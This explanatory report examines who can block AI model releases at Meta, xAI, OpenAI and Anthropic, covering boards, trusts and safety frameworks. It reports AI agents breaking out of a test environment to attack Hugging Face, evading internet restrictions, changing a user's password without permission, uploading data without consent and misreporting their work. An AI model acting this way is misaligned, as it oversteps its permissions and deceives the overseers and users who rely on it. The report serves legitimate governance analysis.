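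Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new or complicated ones. This division is a reasonable way to handle thousands of small changes, but NPR's documents showed Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. If a product team describes its feature badly, the software may also treat a risky change as routine.

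Human reviewers had sometimes failed too. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal chatbot guidelines, a document of more than 200 pages that allowed bots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the guidelines. After Reuters asked about the passages, Meta removed them and said they were errors that contradicted its policies.

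Several departments had reviewed the guidelines, but all of them belonged to the company, which wanted people to enjoy its chatbots. One outside child-safety expert with the power to object might have made more difference than another internal approval.

Meta ran into a similar problem in July 2026, when it released Muse Image, an image generator. The tool let users edit photos that other people had posted publicly on Instagram, without asking for explicit permission. Fortune (2026) reported that many Instagram users were outraged. It is not publicly known whether people or software reviewed the feature, but either kind of review should have checked whether the people in the photos had agreed.

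### Muse, delayed and then released

Meta's personal assistant, also called Muse, runs on Muse Spark. It is an agent, meaning it can use a person's apps to send emails, make payments or book travel. Meta could have released a version in April 2026 but held it back. On September 15, a week after the launch, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed the assistant for several months "to focus on safety and security", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026).

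He used the delay to argue that AI developers need not slow down together. He wrote that people won't use agents that disobey them and that companies that cause harm face lawsuits, so each laboratory already has good reasons to be careful. The argument is strongest for harm to Meta's own customers, who can leave, and much weaker for harm to people who never chose the product, such as someone whose messages are stored on a Muse user's phone.

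Meta did delay the release, which probably hurt its business because the market for such agents was growing quickly. The way the delay ended is less reassuring. In August, when a 14-person start-up called Instinct had a popular agent, Zuckerberg told Wang and the head of AI products, Nat Friedman, that Muse was ready despite the risks. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* attributes this account to three people with knowledge of the meeting. Wang and Friedman knew of problems in recent tests, including one in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. A Meta spokesperson denied that Instinct had prompted the release and pointed to the months of delay.

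Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, said the extra work had let Muse "cross the threshold" of the company's minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy and performance. But during launch week, employees were still reporting that it uploaded sensitive information without permission, according to *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Both accounts can be true if the requirements were low or allowed some failures. Meta had not published the requirements in enough detail for outsiders to check.

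Meta had more to lose by waiting once Instinct succeeded, but the safety case for delay was no weaker. Using Instinct's agent did not expose people to Muse's mistakes, so each month of delay still protected Meta's users as much as before.

By November more than 10 million people had downloaded Muse. One employee reported that it had sent him bank balances that were not his, and another that it had reminded her to answer a message on the encrypted messaging service Signal. Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, another Reuters story, describes more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse had made up the information in many of the apparent leaks between accounts.

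If the account of the August meeting is right, Zuckerberg made the decision himself. It is not known whether Wang also gave formal approval, or whether Meta thought its framework required it for an agent built on a model it had already released. Zuckerberg had hired Wang the year before and controls a majority of Meta's votes through super-voting shares, so neither Wang nor the other shareholders could have forced him to wait.

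### What the Oversight Board can order

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule Zuckerberg, but only on decisions about posts. Meta set up the board in 2020 to hear appeals over what the company removes from Facebook and Instagram and what it leaves up. Meta has promised to follow the board's rulings on whether a post stays up, unless doing so would break the law. It funds the board through a separate trust, which makes it harder for an executive who dislikes a ruling to cut the members' pay.

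The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta has to respond publicly, but it can reject the recommendations. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and looser rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the changes as hasty, but it could not reverse them.

The board's binding power covers AI output only when someone posts it. In 2024, the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up an AI-generated nude image resembling an Indian public figure. It cannot stop Meta from releasing a model that makes such images, and its appeals do not cover private conversations with a chatbot or actions that Muse takes in someone's email.

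### xAI's changing legal form

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation. State records examined by CNBC, which reported the change in August 2025, show that xAI had given up that status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for allegedly abandoning its own public mission. The change freed xAI's directors from their duty to the public purpose, though that duty was weak.

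In March 2025, Musk merged xAI with his social network, X. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI, according to a copy of xAI's news page kept by Longterm Wiki. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and made it a wholly owned subsidiary (AgentWiki's *xAI and Grok*).

By June 2026, the safety framework named the developer as "xAI LLC". A limited liability company does not need a board of directors, and its owner can run it through managers it chooses. Musk runs SpaceX and holds most of its votes, so a manager who refused to release Grok would have little chance of getting support from anyone with power over Musk.

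### A framework without a named approver

xAI was slow to publish its safety rules. The draft that xAI (2025) issued in February 2025 applied only to future models that it was not yet developing, and promised an updated version within three months. The next one, from xAI (2025), is dated August 20, six months after the draft. A version that xAI (2025) wrote to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 followed on December 31.

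The 2025 versions of xAI's framework set numerical thresholds. In August, for example, xAI required Grok to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries before it could be deployed. The June 2026 version (xAI, 2026) has no such numbers. In it, xAI promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for safety, and says its final decision will reflect "an overall judgment" of the evidence.

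xAI does not say whose judgment that is. The two-sentence governance section mentions legal and compliance reviews but names no person or committee. xAI does assign "risk owners" to deal with particular dangers and watch for incidents, but it does not say they can block a release. Google at least has a Launch Review forum, and Meta names the two posts that can approve a model.

In May 2026 xAI, along with Microsoft and Google, agreed to let American and British government institutes test its models before release (ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*). The tests could give xAI's decision-makers evidence that its engineers had missed, but they would still have to act on it.

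### Grok's instructions

In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations on X. xAI said that someone had bypassed its code review process and changed the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. The company promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok 24 hours a day.

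Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update that had exposed Grok to extremist posts on X for 16 hours. The update included instructions not to worry about offending politically correct people. xAI said the fault was separate from the underlying language model.

If that is true, testing the model before release would not have prevented the incident, because a few lines of text changed how a finished model behaved for millions of people. The new checks either didn't cover this update or let it through. X users noticed the result immediately, so the monitoring team should have responded in much less than 16 hours.

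xAI released its next model, Grok 4, the following day. Fortune (2025) reported that it came without the usual safety report, and that the company claimed to have run its own evaluations but gave no details. xAI published a model card on August 20, 42 days after the launch. It may have tested Grok 4 properly, but a company with an effective release review would normally have taken more than a day to check whether the same mistake could happen again.

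Some of Grok's later problems followed from deliberate product choices. SpaceX told investors in May 2026 that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have looser safeguards, increased its legal and regulatory risk. Particle News' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* reports that SpaceX had set aside roughly $530 million for probable legal losses, partly over complaints that Grok had made sexualised images of people without their consent. Lawsuits were making the company pay for some of the harm, but $530 million is only about 0.2% of what SpaceX paid for xAI, so the expense may not have changed many decisions.

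### The three companies against the five tests

| Test | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Executive officers or their delegates approve models; names unknown | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk approves models; Zuckerberg reportedly ordered Muse's release | Approver unknown; Musk controls the parent |
| Information | Approvers get test results from before and after safeguards; the joint board reportedly learned late of the Indian test | Approvers get similar results; staff complaints also go to the Chief AI Officer | xAI promises a full assessment at least once a year; who sees the results is unknown |
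| Independence | Internal audit and board oversight; whether delegates can come from product teams is unknown | Both approvers work in the chain that builds the models; the Oversight Board has no say over releases | No independent reviewer named; who could dismiss a reviewer is unknown |
| Resources | Review staff and computing power unknown | Chief AI Officer must provide enough; amount unknown | Unknown |
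| Durability | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes; Microsoft publishes important ones within 30 days | Meta can rewrite the rules and softened one in 2026 | Four versions in 16 months; public benefit status dropped by 2024 |

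## Could OpenAI's nonprofit overrule its business?

OpenAI's nonprofit has had the legal power to overrule the company's executives since 2019. Its board used that power in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but reinstated him within five days. In 2025 two state attorneys general made OpenAI promise to keep a nonprofit committee that can halt a release. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and shelved a finished model, but no public evidence shows that the nonprofit forced any of these decisions.

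### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Donations did not cover the chips and salaries it needed for this work. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money and put the nonprofit's board in control of it.

The company capped investors' profits. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get everything beyond that. The cap would have mattered a great deal if AGI had turned out to be worth trillions of dollars. But it had little effect on ordinary launches, because investors who hadn't reached the cap gained as much from an extra dollar of profit as they would have in any other company.

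The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the mission, and OpenAI warned investors that they might never see a return. Most directors had to be independent, which OpenAI defined as owning no shares in the company. Microsoft had invested billions but had no seat on the board. Its licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and the board would decide when OpenAI had built it. DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for a similar arrangement.

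### Five days in November 2023

Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and the board had not agreed on replacements. The six remaining directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority of four could remove the chief executive.

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Microsoft found out minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.

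Investors and senior staff spent the weekend trying to get Altman reinstated. The board refused, and on Sunday night it appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. A few hours later Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

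The employees had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, around three times its value at the start of the year. The sale might well have collapsed without Altman. But many employees also trusted him and had not heard a good reason for his dismissal, so plenty would probably have signed the letter anyway.

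### Why the board gave in

Although no court or shareholder overruled the directors, they gave in because they could not keep the company running without its staff. Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, owned the servers OpenAI used, and held a licence to its existing technology. Staff who moved to Microsoft would therefore have had access to much of their code, whereas DeepMind's researchers would have had to leave theirs with Google.

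The board could have held out. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission, a legally defensible position. But a collapse would not have made AI much safer if the same people had then built the same models at Microsoft, where the directors answered to ordinary shareholders.

Others put more of the blame on the board. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new directors, reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It found that the directors had rushed, had not warned important partners, and had not given Altman a chance to answer their concerns. It also concluded that they had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary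 of the findings.

That May, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A board cannot supervise safety processes if it gets false information about them, so her complaint had more to do with safety than WilmerHale's conclusion suggests. She also said that the directors had kept their plans secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. This explains why they were quiet before the vote, but not why they said so little afterwards, when hundreds of employees were deciding whom to support.

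The crisis showed how hard it was to fire a popular chief executive, but refusing a single launch would have been a much smaller demand. Altman would have kept his job, the share sale could have gone ahead, and few engineers would have resigned over a late product. A board that explained its reasons might have won that dispute. But later directors know what happened to those who voted against Altman, and may hesitate to start such a dispute.

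### The Safety and Security Committee

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, according to Lawfare, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately after the two men left. If Leike was right, the nonprofit's board, which controlled the company, had not made management keep its promise.

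OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee later that month. Altman led it, and its job was to make recommendations to the board, according to Roth's *OpenAI has a new safety team*. He left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI also made it an independent committee of the board with the authority to delay a launch, according to Peters's *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*, which meant it could overrule Altman, the chief executive, on launches.

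### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's unusual structure was making it harder to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop this. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

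The new structure took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit cap. The foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rose enormously. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation controls the company through special voting rights, which let it appoint and remove directors regardless of the size of its stake.

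The foundation's stake in the company gives it a reason to avoid delaying launches. Suppose refusing a launch would cut the company's value by 2%. At the 2025 valuation, the foundation would lose $2.6 billion on paper, money it could otherwise give to medical research and other causes. Its directors might sincerely believe that the grants would do more good than the delay. The old nonprofit could expect money only from profits above a cap that OpenAI was far from reaching, so one missed launch would have cost it much less.

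The nonprofit also lost some of its power over Microsoft. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI. An independent panel would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. The board could no longer withhold the most powerful technology from Microsoft by declaring AGI.

#### What the attorneys general required

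The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI accepted several conditions. In safety and security decisions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

The Safety and Security Committee became a committee of the foundation. It can require more safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's standards. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings and receive the same information as its directors.

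If OpenAI ignores these conditions, two attorneys general have grounds to sue. DeepMind's founders apparently had no outsider in that position. But an attorney general is unlikely to learn of a disputed launch in time to stop it, and would probably be reluctant to second-guess a technical judgment that the committee had accepted.

Most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the structure took effect. To block a launch they had approved as company directors, they would have had to reverse their own decision as foundation directors. The attorneys general gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board.

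In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board and the committee. If he did not also join the company's board, he filled the second seat about seven weeks before the deadline. His appointment strengthened the committee's expertise and probably its independence. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

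#### Musk's lawsuit and a stock listing

Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public mission also sought to undo the restructuring. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. OpenAI kept its new structure, but the court did not decide whether OpenAI had honoured its founding promises.

OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing in 2026, though it was still a private company in early October. Going public would not by itself remove the foundation's right to choose the directors, but it would let the foundation and the staff see within minutes how much a refused launch had cost them. In 2023 employees feared losing one planned share sale, whereas at a listed company they could see their shares fall every time the committee intervened.

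### Three levels of review

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a group of senior employees called the Safety Advisory Group is the first to review a new model's risks. The group recommends what to do, and management (Altman or someone he chooses) decides. The board can reverse that decision, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

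In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement now reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (ETV Bharat, 2026, *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model*). Their work may have continued much as before, but combining safety and research made it more likely that one executive would be responsible both for developing a model and for raising objections to it.

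### The August pause

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restored each project separately. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, on the latest models it planned to release.

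The attack was one of two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyber attacks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, then restarted it under new safety and security requirements.

Altman announced the pause, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki discussed it with reporters. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), he describes an urgent need to prepare for similar progress at other developers. OpenAI's post attributes the decision to "we" and does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. Either may have privately asked for the pause, but the public evidence suggests that management made the decision.

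OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to research, but gave no figure. It did estimate that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI will keep using that computing power for monitoring after the pause, while a competitor with weaker monitoring can use the same amount for its products. The pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

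### The September pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

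OpenAI's staff were also slow to stop the agent. Under the rules announced in August, employees who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In September the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they were about two hours late. A board committee cannot meet in 30 minutes, so the engineers on duty need clear authority to stop a run themselves.

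OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents attack its own training systems. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service OpenAI had left connected for purposes such as logging, and these gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards.

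OpenAI did not announce that training had resumed until October 23, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reported. It had disclosed the pause within a week of the incident but took three weeks to disclose that the pause was over. During those weeks, the models were training again and outsiders had no chance to object that the repairs were inadequate. OpenAI again did not say which person or body decided to pause or to resume.

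### The shelved model

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The decision is the best evidence that the company will give up a launch for safety reasons. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of a *Wall Street Journal* report. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

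CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that Jain explained the decision publicly. It is not publicly known whether Jain could have refused the release alone, whether Altman approved the refusal, or whether the board committee took part.

The timing was awkward because the announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company had often presented new products. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and could keep selling it. Business customers would also have disliked a model that exceeded its permissions and misreported its work. The product managers may therefore have had their own reasons to wait.

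*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be responsible for it. The objection would apply even if the foundation had made the decision, since the public does not elect the foundation's directors. OpenAI said it would focus on making later, more capable models safer.

| Decision | Who decided, as far as is known | Known cost | What had already happened |
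|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | Management announced it; no deciding body named | Two weeks of some training; largest run delayed until August 28; extra monitoring | Attack on Hugging Face; early evidence of Astra's cyber abilities |
| September pause | OpenAI announced it; no deciding body named | 11 days; training of one model abandoned | An agent had reached an outside chatbot |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Head of safety explained it; final decision-maker not named | October release lost; amount unknown | Poor alignment test results; no publicly known harm from this model |

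Kolter's committee may have influenced all three decisions in private. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the committee would overrule Altman if he wanted to go ahead with a release.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, doubted that the company was careful enough, even with its pauses. He resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. He had overseen the reports for 12 frontier models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר*.

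Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", which become more serious as models improve, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said the method had worked for chatbots, but agents that act in the world need much more rigour.

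Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reported that he wanted developers to plan more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, which have several layers of protection so that one human error does not cause a disaster. The September incident supports his argument. OpenAI had assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The agent did reach it, and although someone saw the alert, the automatic stop failed. The GPT-6.1 Astra case favors OpenAI more, because the company's tests caught the problem before customers could use the model.

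OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures. According to ynet, it also said it did not hesitate to pause training or delay a launch when necessary. The 2026 record supports the claim about pauses and delays, but does not resolve Robinson's complaint that the company finds too many of its problems after something has gone wrong.

Robinson thought he should have stayed to push for change but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Days earlier, OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the dismissals and his resignation. Any company has to protect its secrets, but the dismissals could make other researchers more cautious about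 sharing concerns outside their own team. Kolter's committee needs to hear those concerns directly, especially when managers have left them out of the papers prepared for the committee.

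## Can Anthropic's trust overrule its investors?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can overrule investors on who fills most of the company's board seats, but it cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model. The company's stock market listing in November 2026 made the trust safer from investors, because neither public shareholders nor Google and Amazon can outvote Anthropic's seven co-founders. The founders can apparently overrule the trust if enough employees support them.

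### How the trust works

The co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started Anthropic the next year. In 2023 they changed the company's charter to create a new class of stock, Class T, and gave it to the trust. Class T pays no dividends and generally has no vote on ordinary shareholder business. It mainly lets the trust elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

The trust gained this power in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The stages depended on how much time had passed and how much money the company had raised, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. The trust was to have its majority by 2027 at the latest.

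The trust is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. They would therefore lose no money if a launch were refused, whereas OpenAI's foundation could lose billions of dollars on paper. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined in January 2026, Anthropic explained that the trustees choose replacements in consultation with the company. Managers can argue against a candidate, but the published wording doesn't give them a veto. The founders still have some lasting influence, because Anthropic picked the first trustees, who then helped to pick their successors.

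Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, joined in 2025. Paul Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's foundation, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 for a government job. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees can take expert advice, but those without AI safety expertise would find it harder to tell Anthropic's researchers that their safety case was wrong.

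Anthropic's trust is legally a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose rather than named people, so no member of the public can sue as a beneficiary if the trustees neglect their job. The trust agreement reportedly allows enforcement by the company and by stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. These are mostly the people whose commercial interests the trust is supposed to balance.

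The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major board actions. This gives them time to object or replace directors before a vote, but not the power to veto those actions. An ordinary model launch probably would not require notice.

### Who chose the directors

The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's seven-member board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston quotes Anthropic's announcement of this majority.

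| Director | Background | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President and co-founder; chairs the board | Stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic | Investors who bought shares from 2023 onwards |
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | Trust |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Trust |
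| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Trust |

When Anthropic listed, the trust still elected four of the seven board seats, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But the trust may not fully control that majority. Kingston answers only "kinda" when he asks whether the trust really elects a majority, and thezvi describes one of the four seats as "trickier" than the others. If the trust needs anyone else's agreement to fill that seat, it controls only three by itself, one short of a majority.

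Directors do not take instructions from the trustees. All seven have the legal duties of public benefit corporation directors, whoever chose them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to persuade its four directors, a majority of the board, to do so, or replace them with people who would. OpenAI's board also had the votes to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not keep him from returning.

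### What Google and Amazon own

Google and Amazon each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. Augment, a firm that trades private shares, reports in *Anthropic's S-1* that Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, some of it conditional on milestones. Google bought more stock when Anthropic went public, in a $26 billion private sale that also included Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies (NTV's *Anthropic'ten ilk halka arzda 1 milyar 127 milyon hisse satışı* (2026)).

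These investments carry almost no votes. The shares sold privately were Class N, which have the same economic rights as the Class A shares sold to the public but carry votes only where the law requires it. Delaware law would require a vote if, for example, Anthropic tried to change its charter in a way that harmed the rights of that class. Thezvi reports that both Google and Amazon get Class N. These shares generally become voting shares if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so someone who bought Google's shares could gain votes that Google itself could not use.

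Google has made a very large investment in Anthropic without controlling it, an arrangement similar to the one it refused DeepMind. Google had less to give up with Anthropic, since it never owned Anthropic's technology and Google Search does not depend on that technology.

Google and Amazon can also influence Anthropic because they supply much of its computing power. Thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic must spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, "regardless of actual usage". These commitments protect the two suppliers' income if Anthropic delays a model, so they have less reason to object. But Anthropic has to pay them even if it has no new model to sell.

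Anthropic can probably afford some delays. In September 2026, before the listing, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year, and the listing brought in much more. Longer delays look harder to afford, because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases in total, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. A board could refuse one launch without risking the company, but delaying launches for years would require new contracts with the suppliers.

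### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, in the largest stock market listing on record. The company sold 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), but the new shareholders have very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, describes a Class F share that the founders hold through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many other shares exist.

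According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can direct it. If no majority agrees, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Dario Amodei therefore needs three other founders to win a shareholder vote over everyone else's objections, whereas Mark Zuckerberg can do so alone at Meta.

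Before the listing, later investors had their own seat on the board. Now the founders' share controls every seat that the trust does not fill. Public investors cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes, even if they all vote together.

#### Who can change the trust

Anthropic originally let a large enough supermajority of stockholders rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The company described this as a failsafe in case the experimental structure went wrong. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not published the details and so had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) later reported that, before November 2025, one of the two ways to amend the rules required 75% of certain votes. That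 figure comes from an automated check, which only partly confirmed it.

Google and Amazon could not use the failsafe because neither company owned voting shares, though many critics worried that they would. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, explained this to TIME, but he did not address the stockholders who did have votes.

Under the prospectus, the founders are now central to any such change. Thezvi reads it to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes on only a few matters. According to thezvi, an employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

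The employees' vote helps protect the trust against four founders who want to abolish it quickly, but it is a weaker safeguard in a dispute over a popular chief executive. Most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against his board in 2023, and Anthropic's might side with Amodei. They will also have money at stake. Employees other than founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, but most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. If the trustees challenged management shortly before mid-May 2027, many employees would still be waiting to sell.

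#### When the founders leave

The founders' extra votes can lapse. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Ordinary shareholders would then fill the seats outside the trust's control, and the trust would keep its own seats. Directors would also serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), so investors could not replace them all at one annual meeting.

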